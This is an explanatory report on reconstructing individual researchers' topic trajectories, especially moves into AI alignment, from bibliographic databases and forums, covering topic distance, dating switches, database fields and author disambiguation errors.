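# Measuring how individual researchers change topic, from publication and forum records

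## What a research trajectory is and how it is measured

A research trajectory is the sequence of topics that one researcher has worked on, in chronological order. People who study science reconstruct trajectories from works, meaning any dated texts that researchers put their names to, such as conference papers, journal articles, forum posts and laboratory reports. Historians use trajectories to connect single careers with the history of a field. For example, *Tracing individual knowledge trajectories in a changing field* (Schlattmann and Vogl, 2026) compares the fifty most-published authors on general relativity with the rest of a literature of about 180,000 records. Other researchers use them to study who moves into a growing field, and from where.

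### Why follow people rather than count papers

Most statistics about research fields are totals. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences and found that AI safety rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The conferences nearly tripled in size over those years, so the number of safety papers rose from about 35 a year to nearly 1,300. These totals don't show who wrote the papers. The growth could come from doctoral students who have never worked on anything else, roboticists who changed direction, or people already in the field writing more.

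*Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to ruling out that last explanation for computer science as a whole. If each paper counts as one unit of credit, split equally among its authors, the number of papers in a year equals the number of authors times their average output. On arXiv, the field's main preprint server, growth in the number of authors accounts for 98.9% of the growth in papers between 2022 and 2025 (on a logarithmic scale). About two-thirds of the authors active there in 2025 first appeared after 2021.

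A first appearance in one database is weak evidence that someone is new to research. Li and colleagues linked arXiv authors to other publication records and found that roughly three-quarters of those who entered arXiv's computer science section between 2010 and 2024 had published before, the largest group of them in computer science itself. *Studying the characteristics of scientific communities using individual-level bibliometrics* (2021) reports that over 60% of authors in AI and Big Data research had already published on other topics. Distinguishing newcomers from established researchers who moved requires following individuals.

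### From raw records to a dated switch

A research trajectory can be drawn as a line on a map of topics. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, represents each author's papers from each five-year period as one point on such a map and joins the points. The total length of the line measures how much the author moved between topics, and the straight-line distance from the first point to the last measures how far the author finished from where they started. An author who leaves a topic and later returns to it has a long line but a short distance.

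A line on a map does not yet tell anyone when a researcher changed topic, and a five-year period is too wide to pin the change to a year. Two more terms are necessary. An active year is a year in which the person has at least one recorded work. A switch is a change of topic that meets a stated rule, with a date attached. Getting from raw records to a switch takes five steps:

1. Collect records of works, with their dates and author names.
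2. Decide which works belong to the same person. The set of works that a database assigns to one person is an author profile.
3. Turn each work into a topic position, which may be a single label or a list of numbers.
4. Measure the topic distance between a work and the same person's earlier works.
5. Apply a rule that decides whether a switch has occurred, and in which year.

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, carried out the whole procedure on computer science. They started from OpenAlex, an open database with about 463 million records, and kept 7.2 million English-language computer science papers with abstracts. In a manual check of 100 authors, the author profiles were 96% accurate. Lu and colleagues labelled each paper AI, systems or theory, and gave each author the most common label among that author's papers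 in each active year. Distance was binary, since two labels either match or differ. They counted any change of label from one active year to the next as a switch, and found 918,862 switches, of which 53.81% were into AI.

That percentage comes from a sample of only 100 authors, so the true accuracy could be nearer 90%. Even an error rate of 4% would affect about 150,000 of the 3.7 million authors whose topics they followed. A profile that mixes a systems researcher with an AI researcher of the same name looks like one person moving back and forth, so identity errors can create switches that never happened. Restricting the collection to computer science hides real switches, because a physicist who takes up AI has no earlier papers in it and appears as a new author. Li and colleagues' finding about prior publications suggests there are many such people.

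### Cosine similarity

Labels that either match or differ are crude. Many studies instead describe a person's work in each period by a list of numbers, and compare the lists by cosine similarity. One multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squares:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

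Suppose the first number is the weight of robot learning in someone's work and the second is the weight of AI alignment. A year of pure robot learning is (1, 0). A later year of (3, 4) is a vector of length 5, so its cosine similarity to the first year is (1 × 3 + 0 × 4) / (1 × 5) = 0.6. A year of pure alignment, (0, 1), has similarity 0 to the first. Doubling the later year's output to (6, 8) leaves its similarity at 0.6. Topic weights are never negative, so the similarity lies between 0 and 1, and 1 minus the similarity serves as a topic distance.

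Jia, Wang and Szymanski (2017), in *Quantifying patterns of research interest evolution*, applied this distance to 14,715 physicists. They compared the topics of each person's first eight papers with the topics of the last eight, using 67 topics from the subject codes of the American Physical Society's journals. Most physicists had moved little, and the share fell exponentially as the distance grew. The measure shows how much a person's topics changed over a career but not when the change happened. It also requires sixteen papers per person, which excludes most people early in their careers.

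How much researchers appear to change topic depends heavily on how finely topics are divided. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) compares researchers in natural language processing who moved to other venues with those who stayed. By OpenAlex's subfield labels, both groups had a median similarity of about 0.95 to their own earlier topics, which suggests almost no change, but about 74% of the papers carried the single label "Artificial Intelligence". Under finer groupings built from the papers, the movers had drifted clearly further than the stayers.

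### Where alignment researchers publish

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend; *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) defines it in much the same way. Part of this research concerns rewards, the scores developers use to train a system. A reward is misspecified if it ranks a system's outputs differently from what the developers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adopts a formal definition in which reward hacking occurs when training on a misspecified reward makes true performance worse. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is a related line of work. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces both alignment and interpretability to the same early agenda for AI safety.

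*An alignment journal features and policies*, a post setting out plans for a new journal, describes alignment research as scattered across journals, conferences, workshops, preprints, organisations' own reports and online forums.

Conferences carry more weight than journals in machine learning. Researchers submit full papers by a deadline, reviewers judge them in a batch, and acceptance counts as formal publication. Submissions to ICLR, one of the largest of these conferences, close in the year before the meeting, so a paper can plausibly be dated to either year.

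A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly before or without peer review. It usually gives the earliest formal date for a piece of research, though researchers may have discussed the idea on a forum earlier. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. arXiv then introduced a new rate limit for all submitters, citing the spread of AI tools.

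The two forums that matter most for alignment are LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a community for improving human reasoning, and its *New User's Guide to LessWrong* now describes a strong interest in making powerful AI safe. The Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018, is a narrower site for alignment researchers. The LessWrong team runs it, and the two sites share a database. The Alignment Forum's FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, says that only about 50 to 100 members could post there without review as of 2021. Everyone else submits posts for review, or posts on LessWrong and waits for a member or administrator to promote the post to the Alignment Forum. Because the same post can appear on both sites, a count of works should include it only once.

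### One career, three readings

Wei Zhang is an invented researcher with ten works.

| Works | Year | Form | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 to W4 | 2019–2021 | Conference papers | Robot learning |
| W5, W6 | 2022 | Alignment Forum posts under the handle "wz_align" | Misspecified rewards |
| W7 | 2023 | arXiv paper | Reward hacking |
| W8 | 2023 | Laboratory blog report | Reward hacking |
| W9 | 2024 | Conference paper | Interpretability |
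| W10 | 2025 | Conference paper | Interpretability |

Take two broad topics, robot learning and AI alignment, and count interpretability under alignment. Let a switch be a change in the most common topic from one active year to the next, dated to the later year. (With finer topics, the turn to interpretability in 2024 would be a second switch. With Lu and colleagues' three labels there might be none at all, since robot learning and alignment could both fall under AI.)

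On the full record, Zhang was active in every year from 2019 to 2025 and switched in 2022, with the two forum posts.

An index that holds only papers lacks W5, W6 and W8, so 2022 is no longer an active year. The last robot-learning paper dates from 2021 and the next work is the arXiv paper of 2023, which puts the switch in 2023, a year late, even though every record in the index is accurate. A study of whether some event early in 2023 drew people into alignment would wrongly count Zhang among them.

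The third reading comes from a database that has the same seven papers but splits them between two profiles, perhaps because Zhang changed employer. One profile holds W1 to W4 and the other holds W7, W9 and W10. Neither contains a change of topic, so the database shows no switch. The field's totals then count Zhang as both a roboticist who stopped publishing after 2021 and an alignment researcher who arrived in 2023 with no earlier papers. Following individuals should prevent this confusion between newcomers and movers.

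Precision and recall are two standard measures of such errors. Precision is the share of works attributed to a researcher that are really theirs, and recall is the share of the researcher's works that the index attributes to them. The papers-only index attributes seven works to Zhang, all correctly, so its precision is 100%. It misses three of Zhang's ten works, so its recall is 70%. If it also attributed three papers by another Wei Zhang to this one, recall would stay at 70%, but precision would fall to 70% because only seven of the ten attributed works would be correct.

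Neither number measures how reliable the date of a switch is. Suppose the index had lost W1, W2 and W8 instead. Recall would again be 70%, but the switch would still be dated to 2022, because W5 and W6 would still be there. The date is less reliable when the missing works are close to the change. This is a concern in alignment, where someone new to the subject may well try out ideas in forum posts before writing a paper.

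### What no record contains

Even the full list of ten works is only a record of publication. Schlattmann and Vogl caution that their two-year periods show when an idea appeared in print, which may not be when it took shape. For example, Zhang may have lost interest in robots in 2020 and spent the next year finishing papers already promised to co-authors, but the list would still place the switch in 2022.

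Publication and forum records don't include private work. If Zhang spent eighteen months on an alignment project that failed or that an employer kept confidential, better name matching or distance measures would not recover it. A researcher may therefore have worked hard during a year with no recorded works.

A list of works also cannot reveal a researcher's intentions. Zhang's list would be the same whether Zhang came to think alignment more important than robotics or the laboratory closed its robotics group and reassigned the staff. Zhang may even have written the robot-learning papers with alignment in mind and never regarded 2022 as a change of direction.

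Counts of works also don't measure effort. W5 may have taken an afternoon and W7 most of a year, but each adds one work to the trajectory.

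## What bibliographic databases record about AI researchers

A bibliographic database records each publication as a set of fields: title, abstract, authors, affiliations, date, venue, references, subject labels and identifiers. Anyone studying changes of topic has only these fields to work with. A paper with no abstract may have no usable topic, and a change of topic can be assigned to the wrong year if the recorded date belongs to a later version of the paper.

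### OpenAlex

A nonprofit runs OpenAlex, which started from the final data of Microsoft Academic Graph, a discontinued database that it took over in 2021. According to OpenAlex's *How it's built*, new records come from Crossref and DataCite (the agencies that register DOIs, the permanent identifiers of publications), from PubMed and arXiv, and from thousands of university repositories. Software also extracts information from more than 50 million open-access PDFs.

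OpenAlex often receives the same paper from several sources, such as a publisher and arXiv. OpenAlex's *Locations* puts the number of separate copies at about 650 million. The matching software merges copies that share a DOI, an arXiv or PubMed number, or a title and author, which leaves about 465 million works. The table is based on OpenAlex's *Attributes*, the reference page for the fields of a work.

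| Field | Where it comes from | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Source record | About 2.3 million works have none |
| Abstract | Various sources, sometimes the full text | Missing from many works |
| Authors | Names on the work, which software groups into author profiles | Search results show only the first 100 |
| Affiliations | Address lines on the work, matched to a registry of institutions | Matching can fail or pick the wrong institution |
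| Date | Usually the earliest electronic publication date of the main version | Other versions may be older |
| Venue | Name on the source record, matched to a journal, conference or repository | Sometimes empty |
| References | Source record or open PDF | Only works already in OpenAlex count |
| Topics | A text classifier | About 10% of works have none |
| Identifiers | DOI, PubMed number and others | The main field shows one DOI even if a work has several |

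Search results list at most 100 authors per paper, but a company's report on a new AI model can have several hundred. A script that collects names from search results misses everyone after the hundredth, although the full record lists up to 5,000.

OpenAlex's data are in the public domain, and anyone can download a complete snapshot. Programs can also query OpenAlex with a free key, which includes $1 of use a day; annual plans start at $5,000. In November 2025 a rewrite of OpenAlex called Walden added 190 million works, mostly datasets and records found in a single repository. The snapshot includes these works, but queries leave them out unless the user asks for them.

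Records of conference papers have been especially unstable. In July 2026 OpenAlex replaced the rules that decide whether a record is an article, a preprint or something else. Mantena, an engineer there, reports that 49.6 million works changed type and that the number of conference papers rose from 2.8 million to 18.2 million. In a blind test of 1,000 works, the accuracy of the types rose from 69.3% to 78.1%. Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, used the venue field instead and found that records from 2018–2024 with a conference as their source fell from 1.33 million to 0.77 million between the September 2025 and February 2026 snapshots. Anyone who selects AI papers by filtering for conferences will therefore get very different people depending on the snapshot date and the database field they use.

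### Semantic Scholar

Semantic Scholar is a free academic search engine from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. It covers more than 200 million papers. Its records hold roughly the same basic fields as OpenAlex's, along with each paper's identifiers in other databases, including arXiv and DBLP. These identifiers make it easy to link records across databases without matching papers by title.

For many papers it also supplies an embedding, a list of numbers computed from the title and abstract so that papers on similar subjects get similar lists. Its subject labels are much less useful here because they are broad fields such as computer science or medicine, so a roboticist who takes up alignment keeps the same label.

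The database also doesn't reliably show who moved from a university to an AI company, or when, because its affiliations come largely from researchers who have claimed their own author pages. Abstracts shown on the website may be missing from the downloadable data for legal reasons. Queries are free but rate-limited, and bulk downloads require a key.

### What the other sources add

Dimensions, a commercial database from Digital Science, connects publications to grants, patents and policy documents. Grants are the most useful of these for dating a switch, since a grant for alignment research may start a year or more before the first paper. Full access requires a subscription, though the company offers free access for non-commercial research on science itself. OpenAlex is catching up on grants, and its *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) lists more than 30 funders whose grants it had already loaded.

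DBLP is a bibliography of computer science maintained by Schloss Dagstuhl, a German research centre. It has no abstracts or topic labels, but its lists of conference papers are carefully compiled and free to download. Researchers often use it to choose which papers to study, then get the contents elsewhere. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, took DOIs from DBLP for 13 AI conferences and used them to fetch 106,622 records from OpenAlex. This method misses papers without DOIs, and some machine-learning proceedings, including those of ICML, have appeared without them. The total of 7,280 papers for the three main language-processing conferences over more than two decades also looks low. Li, Jin and colleagues also excluded workshop papers and papers of six pages or fewer, which is sensible for comparing established fields but leaves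 out work in which someone might first try a new subject.

arXiv has the best dates. Every version of a preprint has its own timestamp, so the first public appearance is usually clear to the day. Authors choose a main category and may add others, which allows some movement to show: robotics and machine learning are separate categories. Alignment has no category, and papers on it are spread over machine learning, artificial intelligence, language and "computers and society". The records contain no reference lists and seldom give affiliations.

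arXiv's rules can alter dates as well. In October 2025 it announced that review articles and position papers in computer science would need to pass peer review at a journal or conference before submission. Researchers new to alignment who begin with a position paper may consequently appear on arXiv months later than they would have before, or not at all.

Many machine-learning conferences handle submissions and reviews through the website OpenReview. It holds submission dates and authors' keywords. It also holds rejected papers from conferences that make them public, such as ICLR. A rejected alignment paper is good evidence that its author had taken up the subject. But coverage begins at different times for different conferences. Lu and colleagues, who collected 26,731 submissions to 45 venues from OpenReview, describe its data before 2017 as very limited. They say NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning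 conference, joined in 2021, so a researcher whose first OpenReview record dates from that year may have been publishing at NeurIPS for ten years.

### Missing abstracts and reference lists

In OpenAlex, just over 60% of works from 2022 have an abstract, compared with about 45% of works from before 2000. Culbert (2024) found fewer abstracts in OpenAlex than in its commercial competitors, Web of Science and Scopus, but similar numbers of references. When OpenAlex built an embedding-based search system in early 2026, it had to create 197 million of the 413 million embeddings from titles alone.

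Older papers are the most likely to lack abstracts, which is a problem for studies of careers. If someone moved into AI at forty, their older papers are the record of their previous topic. A study that discards papers without abstracts can make an established researcher look like a newcomer. Using only the titles keeps those papers in the study but makes their topics less certain, and an error in one paper's topic can make a researcher appear to have changed topic when they didn't.

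A separate fault prevented around 3 million abstracts from 2024–2026 that were already in OpenAlex's processing system from reaching users, until OpenAlex fixed it in early 2026. Studies that used data from before the fix and required an abstract therefore excluded some papers that had one.

References go missing for other reasons. According to OpenAlex's *Citations*, the software takes a paper's reference list from Crossref, PubMed or an open PDF and tries to match each item to a work already in the database. Many Crossref records have no references, and the software drops unmatched items, so an alignment paper that cites mostly forum posts could have a short list even if the extraction worked perfectly. The lists can also be too long. *Help*, a discussion among OpenAlex users, describes a paper with 38 printed references and 43 in the database, partly because different editions of the same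 book count separately.

The gaps affect some researchers more than others. Zhou, Liang and Acuna (2026), in *Widespread reference missingness disparities in open scholarly metadata*, found that OpenAlex was missing more references for articles from less prestigious institutions, lower-impact journals and poorer countries. Among articles from the Global South that were below the median on both institutional prestige and journal impact, 57% had no references recorded. In a regression, journal and institutional prestige accounted for most of the disparity.

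Some of this has probably improved since the study, which was finished around the time of the Walden rewrite. After the rewrite, Haupka found 15% more references for journal articles from IEEE, a large engineering publisher, though IEEE's records were already good. A study that infers topics from references should still report how many people it excludes because their references are missing, and where those people work. Otherwise, apparent differences in who changes topic may actually reflect which journals deposit reference lists.

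### Two versions and several dates

Many machine-learning papers appear first as preprints and later in conference proceedings. A database should treat the two versions as one work. Matching them is easy if their records share an identifier and hard if the authors changed the title, especially if they also added or removed an author.

Crossref's *Discovering relationships between preprints and journal articles* reports 642,000 links between preprints and journal articles. Publishers had supplied 311,000 of these, and only automatic matching found the other 331,000. On test data, the method had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.95. These figures cover preprints registered with Crossref. arXiv registers its DOIs with DataCite, so the figures don't measure how well any database links arXiv papers to conference papers. DBLP lists the arXiv and conference versions separately and leaves users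 to merge them.

If a database doesn't merge a preprint with its published version, it counts the same research twice and can make a researcher seem to work on an old topic for longer. Suppose Wei Zhang, an invented researcher, posted W4, Zhang's last robot-learning paper, in 2021, and a journal published it in 2023 under a new title. A papers-only index would then list one robot-learning paper and one reward-hacking paper for 2023. Because the two topics tie that year, the recorded date of Zhang's switch could move to 2024.

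Merging removes the duplicate but leaves a choice of which date to keep. OpenAlex gives a work the date of its main version, normally the publisher's, even if the same record includes an earlier preprint. If Zhang's 2023 preprint on reward hacking appeared at a conference in 2024, the merged work would probably be dated 2024, two years after Zhang took up the subject in forum posts. Semantic Scholar also combines versions, but its records can pair a conference's name with the preprint's date.

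Mixed dating can reverse the order of two works. A researcher might finish a robotics paper in September 2021, post an alignment preprint in January 2022, and publish the robotics paper in June 2022 without a preprint. The alignment work then comes first in the database, so a researcher who moved once, from robotics to alignment, appears to have moved to alignment and back to robotics. Using the earliest known date for every work reduces the problem but doesn't help with papers that never had a preprint.

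OpenAlex's "created date" is best ignored because it records when a work entered the database. For many older works, that is 24 June 2016, the day Microsoft's data was loaded.

### How OpenAlex assigns topics

OpenAlex has 4,516 topics, grouped into 252 subfields, 26 fields and 4 domains. *Classification of research publications based on data from OpenAlex* describes the underlying method, which used 1.7 billion citation links to cluster 71 million works from 2000–2023, grouping works with many links between them. A language model then generated a name and description for each cluster.

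OpenAlex assigns topics to individual works in a separate step, and it replaced the classifier for this step in October 2026. Its *Topics* describes the new classifier, a version of the open language model Qwen3-8B trained on 2 million works labelled by Claude Opus 5.5. The classifier uses a work's title, abstract and venue name to estimate the probability of each topic, and the most probable becomes the work's primary topic. The old classifier also used citations and was designed to predict a work's citation cluster, which could differ from what most readers would consider its subject.

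Two AI judges from different laboratories chose topics from titles and abstracts without seeing the topics OpenAlex had assigned. The new classifier's primary topic agreed with theirs for 81.7% of a random set of works, against 24.8% for the old one. For the 26 broad fields, agreement was 89.6% against 44.0%. This comparison favours the new classifier, since only that one was built to fit the text. A more neutral check, against the categories that arXiv authors chose for their papers, shows a much smaller gap of 83% against 75% at the level of fields.

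Even 83% is low for following individuals. Take a researcher who never leaves one field and writes one arXiv paper a year. If each paper has a probability e of a wrong label, and errors are independent, the chance that exactly one of two consecutive papers is wrong is

2e(1 − e)

With e = 0.17 this gives 28%, and with the old classifier's e = 0.25 it gives 37.5%. Each such pair looks like a change of field. The real rate is probably lower, because one person's papers resemble each other, so the classifier is likely to repeat the same mistake on them. The errors would also average out for someone who publishes several papers a year. But for people who publish little, a rule that treats every new label as a switch will produce many false switches.

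The new classifier assigns a probability of at least 90% to its label for about 64% of works, and 94.5% of those labels are correct. Keeping only these works lowers the formula's result to about 10%, but discards over a third of the works. Papers that combine two subjects seem the most likely to be discarded, and researchers who are changing topic may write such papers.

OpenAlex has kept a copy of all its old topics from 5 October 2026. A study that began before the change should use that copy throughout or relabel everything with the new topics, because mixing the two would make thousands of people appear to change topic at once.

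### No topic for alignment

The new classifier can only choose from the old list, which covers alignment poorly. Lu and colleagues published the 184 computer-science topics they used, and none is named for alignment or AI safety. The closest include "Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning" and "Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)". OpenAlex also has a topic called "Ethics and Social Impacts of AI", but it belongs to the social sciences and covers much besides alignment. The clustering behind the list stopped in 2023, before most of the growth in safety papers that Silva measured.

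Zhang's early work would probably get the topic "Reinforcement Learning in Robotics". A paper on reward hacking could easily get the same label, because it is also about reinforcement learning and no better topic is available. The interpretability papers would most likely go under explainable AI. These labels would show Zhang changing topic in 2024, but they would not show the move from robots to alignment.

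A study of alignment can't rely on OpenAlex's topics alone and needs its own classifier or a set of texts that experts have labelled. The existing topics can still help describe which fields researchers came from, since robotics, cryptography and most other established subjects have reasonable categories. OpenAlex also lets users run its classifier on their own text, including forum posts, but its published accuracy figures come from catalogued works and may not hold for posts.

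### From 463 million records to 7.18 million

The filters used to select records can determine a study's result. Lu and colleagues started with a December 2025 snapshot of 463 million OpenAlex records. They filtered these by primary topic, language, year (1990 to 2025) and abstract, which left 7,180,635 records, or 1.6%.

The drop looks large because the snapshot covers every discipline and includes the millions of datasets from the Walden rewrite. The drop in the number of authors is more informative. Of 75.8 million authors in the snapshot, 5.3 million had at least one paper in the filtered set. Of those, 1.6 million were excluded because they had only one, and one paper can't show a change. A biologist with thirty papers in biology and one in AI would be among them.

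Each filter excludes work from particular kinds of careers. The topic filter removes alignment research that OpenAlex places under social science or philosophy. The language filter removes the earlier work of researchers who switched to English after first publishing in, for example, Chinese or Japanese. The abstract filter removes a larger share of older papers. Lu and colleagues give the number of records before and after all four filters but not the loss at each one, so it is hard to know which had the largest effect.

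The study has probably also missed some switches at the end of 2025 because of the date of its snapshot. Augustyn (2026), in *Topics missing from many works in latest snapshot*, reported that about 27% of documents had no topic, including more than 32 million articles. Another user replied that the problem began in October 2025 and peaked in November, when, by their estimate, over 80% were missing. OpenAlex added topics to 35 million works in March 2026, but a filter on topic applied to a December 2025 snapshot would have discarded much of the previous two months' research.

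Despite these limits, the switches in that study still describe movement among people with at least two English papers in computer science that had abstracts and topics at the time.

### The sources compared

No single source has good dates, full abstracts and a category for alignment. A workable approach is to find conference papers through DBLP or OpenReview, take the date each paper first appeared from arXiv, and get abstracts and references from OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar. These sources all leave out most forum posts and reports on laboratory blogs.

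| Source | Approximate size | Most useful for | Main weakness for trajectories | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAlex | 465 million works | Breadth, affiliations, topics | Missing abstracts and references; labels that change between releases | Free snapshot; $1 of free queries a day |
| Semantic Scholar | Over 200 million papers | Embeddings, links between databases | Broad subject labels; few affiliations | Free, with rate limits |
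| Dimensions | Over 140 million publications | Grants and their start dates | Cost of full access | Subscription; free for some research |
| DBLP | Over 8 million publications | Complete conference lists | No abstracts or topics; separate preprint entries | Free download |
| arXiv | Over 3 million preprints | Date of first appearance | No references; no alignment category | Free |
| OpenReview | Depends on the venue | Submission dates, some rejected papers | Coverage starts in different years | Free for public records |

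## Deciding which works belong to the same person

Bibliographic databases record authors' names, which don't reliably identify people. "W. Zhang" could be any of hundreds of researchers, and one researcher may publish as W. Zhang, Wei Zhang and Zhang Wei. Author disambiguation sorts the records into author profiles, ideally one per person. A merging error puts different people's works in one profile, and a splitting error spreads one person's works over several.

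OpenAlex profiles can combine different people's work or split one person's work. Li, Jin and colleagues found a profile for Xiaohong Chen with 19,030 publications, equivalent to one a day for 52 years. A review of the database, *OpenAlex* (2025), found Claudia Goldin's publications scattered over three profiles. Goldin won the Nobel prize in economics in 2023, and OpenAlex's homepage suggested her name as an example for an author search.

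### Grouping, scoring and clustering

Most systems work in three steps. Semantic Scholar's S2AND is a well-documented example. Subramanian, King and colleagues (2021) trained and tested it on a combination of eight existing datasets of authors whose identities were already known. The current software package includes the models that Semantic Scholar runs.

The software first groups records by surname and first initial, then compares only records in the same group, because comparing every pair would take too long. For example, the records of a hypothetical Wei Zhang go in the group "W. Zhang" with those of every Wenjing and William Zhang. If a researcher changes surname, their records end up in two groups, and later steps cannot correct this.

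The second step is to score each pair of records in a group. A classifier estimates the probability that one person wrote both. It compares first names, affiliations, email addresses, co-authors, venues, references and years, and accounts for how common the name is. It also compares the papers' subjects, using the cosine similarity between embeddings of their titles and abstracts.

Text similarity was the most valuable of these features, by a small margin. Subramanian and colleagues retrained the system without one feature at a time and measured its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. The average F1 was 0.900 for the full system, 0.879 without the text embeddings, 0.880 without affiliations, and 0.883 without co-authors.

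The third step, clustering, turns these scores into profiles. Every record starts as its own cluster, and the software keeps joining the two closest clusters until no two are closer than a set threshold. The distance between two records is the estimated probability that different people wrote them. The distance between two clusters is the average distance over all pairs of records with one from each cluster.

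Suppose Zhang's seven papers have formed two clusters, four papers on robot learning and three on alignment. There are 12 pairs across the two clusters. Say one pair shares a co-author and has a distance of 0.1, while the other eleven have a distance of 0.8. The average is

(0.1 + 11 × 0.8) / 12 = 0.74

With a threshold of 0.6, Zhang ends up with two profiles. A rule based only on the closest pair would have joined them, but it would also join two different people's profiles because of one bad match, which is probably why it scored lower in the tests (0.878).

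Databases also have to place new papers without regrouping everything. Tuccari, Giammei and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, describe a system called CONNA that finds the best-matching existing profile and then decides whether to add the paper to it or open a new one. This is harder when a researcher has just changed topic, because the first paper on the new subject has to match a profile full of papers on the old one. If it doesn't match, the database opens a new profile, and the researcher's next paper on the new subject will probably match the new profile better.

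### What OpenAlex counts as evidence

OpenAlex's *Disambiguation* lists six signals: similar names, shared co-authors, shared institutions, related research topics, citation patterns (including self-citation), and ORCID, an identifier that researchers register for themselves. In its example, a J. Schmidt writes about 19th-century ketchup production. OpenAlex adds a record with a longer version of the name, the same subject and the same university to Schmidt's profile, and gives a namesake who writes about weasel migration a separate one.

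Using differences in topic to separate authors with the same name is sensible in most cases, since two people with the same name usually work on different things. But if a ketchup historian named Schmidt started studying weasels, his publications would look just like the work of two different Schmidts.

Databases also differ in which error they are designed to avoid. Dimensions leaves profiles separate when the evidence is weak, on the view that combining two people is worse than giving one person several profiles. Cappelli, Colavizza and Peroni (2026), in *A precision-driven evaluation protocol for author name disambiguation*, take the same position, arguing that false associations are harder to correct later. This policy is reasonable for a library catalogue, but in a study of topic changes it produces fewer false switches and misses more real ones. That may be acceptable if the study only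 needs a lower bound on how many people changed topic.

### ORCID and its limits

ORCID launched in 2012. Anyone who registers gets a permanent identifier and controls their own record of works. Many publishers collect the identifier when an author submits a paper and include it in the paper's metadata. Two papers that carry the same correct identifier share an author, however different their subjects. The other signals on OpenAlex's list, except the name, can all weaken when someone changes topic.

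However, many papers have no ORCID identifier. In the transportation research that *Beyond coauthorship* examined, about 56% of author–paper pairs had one. OpenAlex says that ORCID identifiers are present far less often than people assume and that the database does not apply them retroactively. This matters for measuring topic changes because the papers someone published before registering may be the ones on their old topic. If Zhang registered in 2022, the four robot-learning papers would have no identifier.

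Zhang could add those papers to the ORCID record by hand, but that would help more in Dimensions than in OpenAlex. Dimensions compares the lists on ORCID's site with its profiles. Porter inspected OpenAlex's code in *What It Costs to Trust a Source* (2026) and found that it reads identifiers from each work's metadata and does not use those lists.

Some identifiers are also wrong. OpenAlex estimates that ORCID metadata is about 95% accurate, and says that earlier versions of its system spread the remaining errors by trusting the identifiers completely. *Significant errors in author information* (Augustyn, 2026) describes a profile that combined someone who had written a paper on metallic alloys with at least one biomedical researcher. The profile's ORCID identifier belonged to someone who studies proteins. In a study of topic change, that profile would look like one researcher moving between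 metallurgy and biology.

Wrong identifiers can also keep one person's profiles apart. *Beyond coauthorship* used ORCID to make several thousand merges of OpenAlex profiles. The method failed on some small profiles that had an established researcher's name and institution but someone else's identifier.

### Why a change of topic affects identity

A database that uses topic as evidence of identity will tend to record someone who changes topic as two or more people. This is a problem for any study of topic changes, because the likelihood of an error depends on what the study is trying to measure.

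When a researcher changes topic, the other signals often change too. Suppose Zhang left a university robotics group for an alignment organisation. The later papers would have a new affiliation, new co-authors, new references and a new subject, so four of OpenAlex's six signals would suggest a different person. The other two are the name, which is very common, and the ORCID identifier, which the early papers lack. The database would probably assign the early and later papers to different people, which would hide the change of topic.

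If Zhang had taken up alignment in the same laboratory with the same colleagues, the profile would have been much less likely to be split. The switches that remain visible are therefore a biased sample. They probably include too many people who moved gradually or with their co-authors, and anyone studying them could easily conclude that most researchers change topic this way.

In an invented example, 20 of 100 researchers have switched topic. The database mistakenly gives two profiles to 20 of the 80 who stayed on their topic and to 10 of the 20 who switched, dividing the switchers' work at the point where they changed. Only 10 of the resulting 130 profiles show a switch, so the apparent rate is 7.7%, although the true rate is 20%. If the database had split only a quarter of the switchers too, 15 of 125 profiles would show a switch, or 12%. Splitting therefore lowers the apparent rate even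 when it is unrelated to topic, and lowers it further when switchers are more likely to be split.

Merging errors usually add false switches. Suppose the database keeps Zhang's seven papers together but adds two robot-learning papers from 2024 by another Wei Zhang. The profile's most common topic each year is now robot learning until 2021, alignment in 2023, robot learning in 2024 and alignment again in 2025, so one real switch has become three. A merge can also hide a switch. If the other Wei Zhang had published two robotics papers every year from 2023 to 2025, the profile would never appear to leave robotics.

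### The same score for opposite errors

Accuracy scores for disambiguation often hide this difference. A common one is B³, which gives each work a precision and a recall and then averages them. Let P be the profile that contains a work, and T the full set of works by its real author. For each work,

precision = |P ∩ T| / |P|

recall = |P ∩ T| / |T|

where |P ∩ T| is the number of works in both sets. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

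If Zhang's seven papers are split into one profile of four and another of three, precision is 1 because neither profile contains anyone else's work. Recall is 4/7 for each paper in the first profile and 3/7 for each paper in the second. The average recall is 25/49, or 0.51, which gives an F1 of 0.68.

If the same seven papers instead come from two people, a roboticist with four and an alignment researcher with three, and the database puts them all in one profile, recall is 1, precision is 25/49, and F1 is again 0.68. This merge makes it look as if one person switched between robotics and alignment, whereas the split hid a real switch.

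Cappelli and colleagues therefore report the two errors separately. If a profile contains works by g people, its merging error is (g − 1)/g. If a person's works are spread across p profiles, that person's splitting error is (p − 1)/p. They average merging error over profiles and splitting error over people. Zhang's split scores 0 for merging and 0.5 for splitting, and the merged pair scores 0.5 for merging and 0 for splitting.

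Even separate averages do not show whether errors are more common for people who changed topic. Subramanian and colleagues break down their results by the estimated origin of the name, the year of the paper and the number of papers an author has, but not by change of topic. There is only indirect evidence on how much topic matters.

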